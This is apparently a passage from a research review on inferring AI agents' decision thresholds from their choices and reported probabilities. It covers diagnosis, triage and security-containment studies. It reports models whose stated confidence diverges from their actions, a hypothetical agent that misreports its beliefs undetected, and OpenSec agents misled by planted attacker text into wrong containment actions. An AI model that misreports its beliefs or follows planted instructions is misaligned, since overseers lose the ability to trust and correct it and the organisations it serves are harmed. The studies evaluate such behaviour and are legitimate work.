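The problem of inferring a threshold from decisions comes from research on discrimination. According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), Becker introduced the outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed for each group instead of how often each group receives a favourable decision. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank seems to hold minority applicants to a higher standard. But repayment rates can differ even under a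 single standard, if more of one group's borrowers are very safe.

In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel developed a threshold test that estimates each group's threshold and risk distribution together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the simpler outcome test can give misleading results. A company that compares the share of correct account freezes between two groups of customers could be misled in the same way. Laidlaw and Russell suggest using inverse decision theory on each group separately and comparing the thresholds directly.

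Looking only at marginal cases also avoids the problem. Among the 100 servers that the first agent isolated on the weakest evidence, 6 had intruders, so its threshold is at most about 6%. But to pick out those servers, the principal needs an intrusion probability for each one, and the agent may be the only source of these probabilities.

### Estimating costs from reported probabilities

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, describe a patient to a model and ask how likely a certain diagnosis is. In a separate conversation, they describe the same patient and ask the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then look for the costs that make the model's decisions most likely, given its reported probabilities.

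Models don't always make the same choice at the same probability, so the method allows for some randomness. It uses the logit model, a standard tool in economics, which assumes that an agent usually takes the cheaper action and does so more reliably as the difference in cost grows. For a server that the agent can only isolate or leave running, the chance of isolation is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP.

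At the threshold the two actions cost the same, so d is 0 and the chance of isolation is 50%. Here are two agents with the same threshold:

| Reported probability | Chance of isolation if c_FP = 2 and c_FN = 38 | Chance of isolation if c_FP = 1 and c_FN = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31% | 40% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 88% | 73% |

The ratio of the fitted costs gives the threshold, and their size shows how strictly the agent follows it. Their size does not measure how much money is at stake, so Yamin and colleagues report only ratios.

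Deferring has its own fitted cost, which helps set the range of probabilities in which the model defers, as the cost of asking did for the server agent.

Engineers who can read a model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next piece of text, may not need repeated decisions to measure this randomness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses these scores. If the decision is a single word such as "isolate" or "leave", the gap between the two words' logits shows how strongly the model favours one, and a gap of zero marks the threshold. This method is harder to apply to an agent that reasons at length before it decides.

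### What models say about their own costs

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The diagnoses concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in infants. The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use, then checked how often its decisions were the best ones under those costs and under the fitted ones:

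| Model | Decisions matching the costs it stated | Decisions matching the fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

Every model's stated cost ratio, meaning how much worse a missed disease is than a false diagnosis, was higher than the ratio its decisions implied. A principal who relied on the stated ratio would expect the model to act on weaker evidence than it actually needs. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general made little consistent difference.

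The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to explain these same decisions. It is also easy to fit costs to a model that nearly always makes the same decision. With minimal reasoning on the diabetes cases, GPT-5 matched its fitted costs 98.6% of the time and never matched its stated costs, and several of the models deferred almost every time in some settings. Such decisions show that the model acts as if deferring has a low cost but, like the clear cases in inverse decision theory, they reveal little about how it weighs the two errors.

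The gap remains when diabetes is excluded. Across the other three conditions, the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its fitted costs 77% of the time and its stated costs 32% of the time. The evidence is weaker for Llama, whose decisions matched its stated costs slightly better than its fitted ones for both fever and crying. Fitted costs can match fewer decisions than stated costs because the method maximises the likelihood of the decisions, not the number of matches.

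Economists have long distinguished what people say they prefer from what they choose, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests self-reports under more controlled conditions. It trains a model to make choices that follow known numerical preferences, then asks the model for those numbers, which it was never trained to report. Researchers can compare the reported numbers with both the training targets and the model's choices.

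Hypothetical choices may also differ from real ones. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that most studies of models' preferences ask what a model would choose without making it face the consequences. In its tests, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they picked. The diagnoses in Yamin and colleagues' study didn't affect any patient's treatment, so an agent with real control over servers might weigh errors differently.

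### How errors in the reports affect the estimate

Yamin and colleagues checked whether inaccurate reports would distort their estimates. Random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5%. Averaging five reports for each patient changed the ratio by less than 2%.

These checks cover random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not consistent ones. An agent might always report a 5% chance when it acts as if the chance were 50%. Its reports would be steady from one conversation to the next, and the method would infer a cost ratio of 19 even though the agent weighs the errors equally.

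Asking for a probability can also change the decision. When the researchers included the model's own earlier estimate in the prompt, all four models deferred less readily, and 85% to 100% of their decisions were consistent with the newly fitted costs. An engineer could therefore make an agent more predictable by having it state a probability before it acts, but doing so might change the agent's threshold.

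### Telling a model which costs to use

The same method can test steering, which means using prompt instructions to change an agent's threshold. Yamin and colleagues told the models what a false positive, a false negative and a deferral would cost, then re-estimated the costs from the new decisions. The estimated cost ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, though some moved too little or too far. A minority moved the wrong way, and this was more common for the ratio between the two errors than for the cost of deferring.

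A model that moves only partway to the requested cost ratio can still have a threshold far from the intended one. Suppose a model starts with a ratio of 4 and the principal asks for 19. If it moves halfway on the researchers' logarithmic scale, it reaches a ratio of about 8.7, so its threshold falls from 20% to about 10% instead of 5%.

GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short of it. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek was the most likely to move in the wrong direction. Because the errors differ between models, a principal can't correct for them by always asking for a more extreme ratio than it wants.

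The fitted costs also helped predict how much an instruction would help. Yamin and colleagues calculated how far losses would fall if each model fully adopted the requested costs, and the result had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs estimated after the instruction. The second figure isn't a forecast, since it uses the decisions that followed the instruction, but it suggests that most of the shortfall came from models adopting the wrong costs.

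Supplying better probabilities had a less predictable effect. The actual benefits had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with predictions that assumed only the models' beliefs had changed. Under that assumption, the benefit should have been greatest where those beliefs were most wrong. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the predictions also allowed for a change in the fitted costs. A company that connects its agent to a better detector should therefore measure the agent's threshold again, even if the agent's instructions about costs haven't changed.

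### Whether a reported probability is a belief

Inferring a threshold this way assumes that the agent's reported probability is related to its decision. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to check this. One is to test whether the report contains everything the agent knew. Suppose an agent reports a 5% chance of an intruder on each of 1,000 servers, isolates half of them and leaves the rest running. If 8% of the isolated servers have intruders and only 2% of the others do, the agent used information that its reports left out.

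The other check is whether the agent becomes more willing to act as the reported probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that if the decisions pass both checks, some nearly rational agent with exactly the reported beliefs could have made them. The proof doesn't assume any particular costs, and it allows the agent to choose with some randomness.

They applied the checks to the same four model settings and medical conditions, with 200 cases for each condition. All 16 combinations failed the first check. Knowing the decision as well as the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three settings. Recalibrating the reports didn't remove the problem. On the second check, nine combinations passed clearly, six were borderline, and one (Llama on infant fever) failed.

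The stronger models' reports are therefore incomplete but useful descriptions of what drives their decisions. Passing both checks wouldn't prove that a report is sincere, and Yamin and colleagues say that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs undetected. An agent that consistently reports 5% when it acts as if the chance were 50% would also pass, because its reports would still be higher for more suspicious servers and it would still act more readily on higher reports.

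Detecting that kind of distortion requires decisions with known costs. Suppose the principal tells the agent to isolate any server that has at least a 5% chance of containing an intruder. If the agent's reports match the probabilities it acts on, it will start isolating servers at a reported 5%. If it acts on odds 19 times as high as those it reports, it will start at a reported 0.3% or so.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

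*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports tests of this kind on nine models, using 500 cases from each of three areas. In the first, the model decided whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted the results of social-science experiments.

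The researchers asked the model 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a decision without mentioning costs. The other 12 gave thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%, each in three equivalent ways. For 5%, the model was told that it should act at a probability of 5% or more, that a false negative cost 19 times as much as a false positive, or that it could accept a bet that would win 19 points or lose 1.

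Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. Each type of decision had its own threshold on that number. They tested this by estimating the number from some answers and using it to predict the rest. With the most capable models, the predictions put two differing answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two numbers per case, or a more flexible link between the number and the answers, didn't improve the predictions.

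For the best models, the reported probability alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This supports using reported probabilities to estimate thresholds, at least for capable models answering similar questions.

The wording of the costs mattered less in stronger models. Of the three models for which Smolin and Wilder show inferred thresholds, GPT-5.6 Terra was the strongest and came closest to the stated thresholds in all three wordings. The weaker models' thresholds depended on the wording and were often higher when acting meant accepting a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this. An engineer who measured a weaker model's threshold with bets might wrongly expect it to require the same confidence before isolating a server.

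The result for GPT-5.6 Terra is evidence against a large, consistent distortion. If the model had acted on much higher odds than it reported, its decisions should not have matched the stated thresholds. But the prompts included an instruction to reason before answering, so the model could have written down a probability and compared it with the threshold. Without a stated threshold, it may not calculate a probability, so it is still an assumption that the same belief guides both kinds of decision.

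A model's probability estimate can also change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. If an agent gives a probability in one conversation and decides in another, as in Yamin and colleagues' method, the decision may be based on a different estimate from the one it reported. Engineers can reduce this problem by taking the probability and the decision from the same line of reasoning.

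### When confidence and action diverge

Other studies find larger gaps between models' stated beliefs and their actions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for the probability of future events, then had them bet on those events at real market odds. In every setting, each model's bets matched its stated beliefs at most 79% of the time, and in many settings the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more than half the time. Six of the seven models had chosen the right side in a simpler coin-toss test, so most of them could follow the task.

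Some of these bets may have been reasonable. The models saw the market price only when they bet, and the price is evidence. A model that first estimates 60% and then sees a market price of 80% may raise its estimate, so betting against the event is no longer the obvious choice.

That explanation doesn't apply to a second experiment, in which the models answered factual questions and could use a search tool described as reliable. Pal and colleagues checked only whether a model searched more when it was less confident. They didn't assume a particular threshold for searching, since models may reasonably differ on how unsure they need to be before they search. The relationship between confidence and searching was moderate for most models and close to zero for some. A high penalty for searching could explain why a model rarely searches, but no fixed penalty explains why it searches about as often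 when it is confident as when it is unsure.

Better-calibrated models weren't reliably more consistent. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the experiments, although seven models are too few to measure it precisely.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. A correct answer earned 1 point, and declining to answer earned 0. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never declined, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed.

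An observer who saw only the answers couldn't tell whether the models were nearly certain or were ignoring the penalty. Their stated confidence suggests they were ignoring it. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to that confidence, every model they tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, lost fewer points at high penalties. But all of them still scored below zero on average, so they would have done better to decline every question. The models were therefore also overconfident.

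*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) questions whether stated confidence is a probability. Models answered a question and rated their confidence before learning that they would have to choose whether to give the answer to a user or withdraw it. In four models that didn't use extended reasoning, the ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Probabilities calculated from the models' internal scores for the possible answers predicted both about equally well.

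Kumaran's result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, because a model's confidence can predict which answers it will withdraw even if a higher penalty doesn't make it withdraw more answers.

An agent's costs are hard to infer from its decisions if its reported probabilities already reflect its reluctance to make one of the errors. Suppose an agent is reluctant to miss intruders, and therefore reports a 50% chance of one when the evidence supports only 5%. If it isolates servers at a reported 50%, Yamin and colleagues' method will imply that it weighs the two errors equally. Comparing its reports with known outcomes would expose the mismatch, since only 5% of the servers it puts at 50% would have intruders. But the comparison wouldn't show whether the agent overestimates the threat or exaggerates its reports to avoid missing an intruder. To find out, engineers would have to give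 it accurate probabilities or different costs and see how its decisions change.

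## The thresholds language models use and how instructions move them

One way to separate a model's threshold from its beliefs is to tell it how likely it is to be right and see whether it acts. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) did this with eight language models in *Act or Escalate?*. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated to a human. The correct answers came from records of human decisions, such as whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

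The prompt for each case included a statistic from a decision tree (a simple prediction model), for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. A language model that predicts approval for such an applicant should expect to be right about 91% of the time. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy. They took the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

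If a wrong answer costs R times as much as escalating, an agent should act only when its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/R. Running this rule backwards gives the cost ratio that would justify each model's threshold:

| Model | Acts above | Cost of a wrong answer, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
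| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means the line predicts the model will mostly escalate even when it is certain to be right, which no cost ratio can justify. These two figures come from extending the line beyond the data. Several models also escalated more at some higher accuracies than at lower ones, so the thresholds are rough summaries.

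Neither a model's size nor its developer predicts its threshold. The larger Qwen model is 25 percentage points more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is 38 points less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. If a company switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini without changing its instructions, its agent would act on many predictions that it previously escalated.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the statistic and used each model's new escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. The inference assumes that removing the statistic changes only a model's estimate of its accuracy, not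 how it weighs the costs.

The threshold can also depend on the subject. In a fifth test, models predicted which people a survey respondent would want a self-driving car to save. They escalated 68% to 100% of these cases, and the statistic made little difference. Qwen3.5-9B escalated 68% of them even though its predictions were right 61% of the time, which is above the 56% at which it usually starts to act.

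### Stated costs and reasoning

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the correct threshold at 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before deciding. The table gives the share of decisions that were the best ones at that cost ratio:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
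| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

A model that isn't given the costs can match them only by luck, so the low scores without stated costs aren't a failure to follow instructions. For Qwen, neither stating the costs nor adding reasoning helped much alone. Reasoning without stated costs improved its predictions, but it escalated less and acted on too many weak predictions. With both reasoning and stated costs, it could work out that a 30% chance of an error costing 4 is worse than one escalation. GPT-5-mini improved with stated costs alone, though OpenAI doesn't let users switch off its reasoning completely. The tests with more reasoning used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

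Further training worked better than any prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers. Each answer derives the error rate from the accuracy given in the prompt, multiplies it by the cost ratio, and compares the result with 1, the cost of escalating. The trained model then made the best choice in essentially every case, at cost ratios from 2 to 50 and on film ratings, which were not in its training data. The only reported error was in a case where both choices cost the same.

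The model had learned the arithmetic but not how to judge its own accuracy, so an agent trained this way needs a reliable source of probabilities. When the researchers removed the statistic from the prompt, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it in the calculation. The share of best decisions fell to about 84% overall, but the effect depended heavily on the cost ratio. If an error costs 50 times as much as escalating, the threshold is 98%, so the model correctly escalated whichever figure it made up. If an error costs 4 times as much, the threshold is 75%, and the model made the best choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

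The study covers yes-or-no predictions with known, fixed costs. It counts a prediction as correct if it matches what the person did, even when that was a lender's unreasonable refusal.

### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

A patient who asks a chatbot for advice usually gives neither a probability nor a cost ratio. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how OpenAI's consumer health service handled such requests. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and made 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a friend had called the symptoms harmless. The service had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

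The service caught the emergency in 31 of 64 responses (48%). In the other 33, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses came from only four descriptions of two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate test of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, the service had no misses in 128 responses.

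The model told 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, so it wasn't reluctant to recommend care in general. Choosing among four levels involves three thresholds, and these results fit a low threshold for an appointment and a high one for the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues instead suggest a bias towards the middle of the scale. The recommendations alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

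They also do not show whether the model failed to recognise emergencies or recognised them but required too much certainty before sending someone to hospital. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, using GPT-5-mini, which the service reportedly ran on, and five other models. As in Yamin and colleagues' diagnosis study, they asked in one conversation for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and in another for a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency department.

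They drew an ROC curve from the probabilities, plotting emergencies caught against unnecessary referrals, and compared it with the actual decisions:

| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The curve itself is low | The model can't tell emergencies from other cases |
| The curve is high, but the decisions are at the wrong point on it | The threshold is unsuitable |
| The decisions are below the curve | The model isn't making full use of its own probabilities |

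For the four models compared most closely, the area under the curve was 0.95 to 0.99, where 1 means that every emergency received a higher probability than every other case. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of non-emergency patients to hospital. Without instructions about costs, the other model families caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of non-emergency patients to hospital.

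Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as costly as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Lowering a threshold normally increases unnecessary referrals too, so this result suggests that the instruction also made the model's decisions more consistent with its probability estimates.

Yamin and colleagues caution that an unsuitable threshold doesn't explain the whole gap. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of unnecessary referrals, and it may not have followed any single threshold. They also couldn't test the service itself, because the original version is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its instructions or safeguards. GPT-5-mini's decisions matched the service's published ones better than any other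 model's did, but hidden instructions could still have caused some of the misses.

Another weakness is that the 64 emergencies are variations on four descriptions, so the high areas under the curve show little about other emergencies. Yamin and colleagues also analysed 1,248 cases, counting a case as an emergency if doctors were unsure whether the patient should go to hospital or see a doctor within 48 hours. The area under the curve fell to between 0.86 and 0.94, which is still high enough to suggest that the models ranked patients well.

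### How stated costs moved each model family

Yamin and colleagues also tried seven cost ratios, from a missed emergency being 100 times as bad as an unnecessary referral to the reverse. They used the logit method to estimate the ratio behind each model's decisions from its reported probabilities. When given no ratio, all the models gave more weight to missed emergencies than to unnecessary referrals, but the size of the difference depended on the model and the amount of reasoning.

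A model can give missed emergencies a heavy weight and still miss many of them, because the estimated threshold applies to the probabilities the model outputs, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. For example, a model with a 10% threshold will send patients home if it gives them a 5% probability of needing emergency care, even if half of them actually need it.

The effect of stating a ratio depended on the model:

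| Model | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Followed it closely, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 models, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 models, with minimal or no reasoning | Changed little |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction, but not far enough |

The Claude models fell short mainly at extreme ratios. Yamin and colleagues don't identify the cause. It probably isn't too little reasoning, because the models fell short at all three reasoning levels. They may be combining the requested ratio with their own view of how bad a missed emergency is. If a model is told that an unnecessary referral is ten times as bad as a missed emergency, it should refer a patient only when the probability of an emergency is above 91%. A model that sends a patient to hospital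 at 70% is disobeying that instruction, though many doctors would agree with its decision. A principal with good reasons for an extreme ratio would still get the wrong threshold.

Besides stating the costs, the researchers told the models they were trained in decision analysis and asked them to make the choice with the lowest expected cost. Results were similar when the researchers gave the matching probability threshold instead of the costs.

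### How the answer format affects the result

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each of Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 descriptions to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original test had required a letter from A to D and banned clarifying questions. For the four emergency descriptions, the miss rate depended on the format:

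| Description | Answer | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, under the original rules | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 21% |

Two language models sorted the free-text answers into the four levels. Every miss on the rewritten descriptions was an answer they classed as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day, or to check their blood sugar and ketones and go to the emergency department if the results were high. Across all 60 rewritten descriptions, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report. The scale has no level for gathering more information, although that can be the best choice.

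Format can also have the opposite effect. In another test with one asthma case, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each chose the letter for emergency care in at most 6 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats. Because the models wrote a new answer for each format, the study can't fully separate changes in their advice from changes in how it was scored.

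Doctors may also disagree about which cases are emergencies. The doctor who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. Asthma cases make up half of the 64 emergencies in the original test. ChatGPT Health missed 5 of the other 32, or 16%.

Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5's advice was not urgent enough in 8% of its responses to high-risk respiratory cases, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Each figure is based on 50 responses. The cases differ from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so these figures don't show how much models have improved since then.

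### When a larger number has the wrong effect

A model can respond to a stated cost ratio without understanding it. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2024: the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5 and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1. Each model read the records of 768 patients and classified their risk of diabetes as high or low, answering in one word without reasoning first. The prompts stated 11 cost ratios, in three wordings.

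The mirror test checks whether a model shifts its answers in opposite directions when the costs are reversed. The model should become more likely to answer "high" when a missed case goes from twice to 20 times as costly as a false alarm, and less likely when a false alarm goes from twice to 20 times as costly as a missed case. A model passes if most patients' results move in the right direction in both comparisons.

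Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed. Both were larger models with the original wording. The table shows the average change in the log-odds of "high" (the logarithm of the odds) for four of the combinations:

| Model and wording | Missed cases cost 20, not 2 | False alarms cost 20, not 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, original | +0.71 | −0.24 | Pass |
| Qwen 32B, original | +0.46 | −0.67 | Pass |
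| Qwen 7B, original | +0.27 | +0.27 | Fail |
| Qwen 32B, "20-fold more serious" | −1.45 | +0.08 | Fail |

Replacing 2 with 20 raises Qwen 7B's odds of "high" by about 31%, whether the number describes false alarms or missed cases. If a hospital wants fewer false alarms and tells this model that they are 20 times as bad as missed cases, it will get more false alarms than if it had written 2. Similarly, the more strongly a principal objected to isolating healthy servers, the more of them a server agent with the same fault would isolate.

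Liu and colleagues average the two changes to measure the response that ignores the instruction's direction, and halve their difference to measure the response that follows it. For Qwen 7B, the average is 0.27 and half the difference is almost exactly zero. For Qwen 32B with the original wording, the values are −0.11 and 0.57.

An engineer who tested Qwen 7B only by raising the penalty for missed cases would miss the fault, because the model would shift in the correct direction for 91% of patients. The prompt's wording also matters. When the prompt described a missed diagnosis as 20-fold rather than 2-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert, Qwen 32B became much less likely to answer "high".

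The number of passes depends partly on which ratios the researchers compare. At a ratio of 10 instead of 20, Llama 70B moved in the right direction on average with all three wordings, although in one case it did so for only 51% of patients when false alarms became more costly. The mirror test also doesn't check the size of the change, so a model can pass it and still use the wrong threshold.

The models had the necessary information. Liu and colleagues could estimate each patient's risk from the models' internal activations about as well as standard prediction methods do. They could also detect which error the prompt described as worse, although in the early layers this may only reflect the different words in the prompts. Larger numbers changed the activations in similar ways whichever error they described, which is consistent with the failures on the mirror test.

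### Agents with containment tools

The models in these studies gave advice or chose whether to escalate. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) has models defend a simulated company network. An attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches the company's data and tries to copy it out. The model has 15 steps in which it can read logs, emails and alerts, isolate machines, block internet domains and reset user accounts. Some of the evidence contains text that the attacker planted to mislead the model.

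Barnes tested four models on 40 incidents each and later added four more in *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026):

| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Share of acted-on incidents with a wrong action | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 |
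| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 62% | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 86% | 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 93% | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 98% | 7.8 |

GPT-5.2 acted in every incident and took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of them, but roughly 70% of its individual actions were correct. It took about 43 wrong actions for every 100 correct ones.

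Every incident contains a real attack, so acting isn't necessarily a mistake. Barnes argues that the models lack restraint rather than the ability to detect threats, because they always identified the real threat when they acted. Sonnet 4.5 appears more restrained than GPT-5.2 mostly because it did nothing in 15 incidents, and in all 15 the attacker reached the stage of copying data out. Sonnet 4.5 took a wrong action in 45% of all incidents, but in 72% of those where it acted.

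These counts don't reveal the models' thresholds. Unlike the triage study, OpenSec doesn't collect probability estimates, so it can't distinguish a low threshold from an exaggerated estimate of the threat. It also doesn't test how different stated costs would change the models' behaviour. The prompt lists every containment tool with examples of how to use it, which may encourage the models to act.

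Reading evidence first was not enough to prevent mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 read trusted evidence about the target before 72% of its containment actions, the highest share of any model, but still took a wrong action in 37 of 40 incidents.

Planted text explains some of GPT-5.2's errors. The model used details from realistic planted text, such as fake security notices, in 25% of incidents and from more elaborate text in 7%, but it took a wrong action in 82.5%. It also repeatedly blocked harmless billing and human-resources domains. Barnes attributes this to habits learned in training, a plausible but untested explanation.

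### What the OpenSec score rewards

In OpenSec, a model gains 1 point for each correct containment action, loses half a point for each wrong one, and loses nothing for failing to contain a threat. Each mistake should be measured against the best action. Leaving a compromised machine alone gives up the 1 point for isolating it, while isolating a healthy machine loses half a point. Inaction is therefore the worse mistake, although Barnes describes the scoring as penalising wrong action more than inaction. The cost ratio is 2, which would put the threshold at 33%. The model also loses 0.1 points for every step, including containment actions, which raises the threshold to 40%.

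After a few mistakes, the threshold can fall much lower. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the penalty for wrong actions is capped at 1 point for each type of action. Once a model has blocked two harmless domains, blocking another adds only the 0.1-point penalty for the step, so to maximize its score the model should block any domain more than 10% likely to be malicious.

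Investigation can still be worthwhile because the penalty for each step is so small. If one more step would show whether a machine was compromised, a model that hasn't reached the penalty limit should take it when the probability of compromise is between about 11% and 83%.

GPT-5.2 averaged 3.07 points and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.37, so the score can favour the model that makes more wrong containments. Barnes acknowledges that the score alone can't establish whether an agent is ready for use. Barnes also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using the components of this score. After training, the model acted in 75% of incidents and took a wrong action in 70%.

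### Why the results differ

The evidence is strongest for the effect of reasoning, because two of the studies tested the same models with and without it. Stating the costs improved Qwen3.5-9B's decisions by about 2 percentage points without reasoning and 17 with it. In the triage study, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models followed stated ratios closely only when they reasoned. Liu and colleagues required one-word answers, which may explain some of the models' failures in their study.

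OpenSec is less informative about the effect of reasoning. Barnes used each model's default setting, under which Kimi K2.5 reasoned but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did not. Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.5 took wrong actions in the same number of incidents, but they differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate that effect.

Stronger models seem to follow stated costs better, but their default thresholds are no easier to predict. GPT-5.4 followed the triage ratios with minimal reasoning, while GPT-5-mini needed more. Only the larger models passed the mirror test. But larger models were sometimes more willing than smaller ones to act without escalating and sometimes less willing, and the newer Claude models made wrong containments in more incidents than Sonnet 4.5 did.

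The task can make the same instruction easier or harder to follow. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5-mini improved by 11 points when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju stated the costs, but its threshold barely moved in the triage study. One likely reason is that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave the model an accuracy figure, while in triage it had to estimate the probability itself. The studies also measure different things, since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju score decisions at a single cost ratio and the triage study tracks the threshold across seven.

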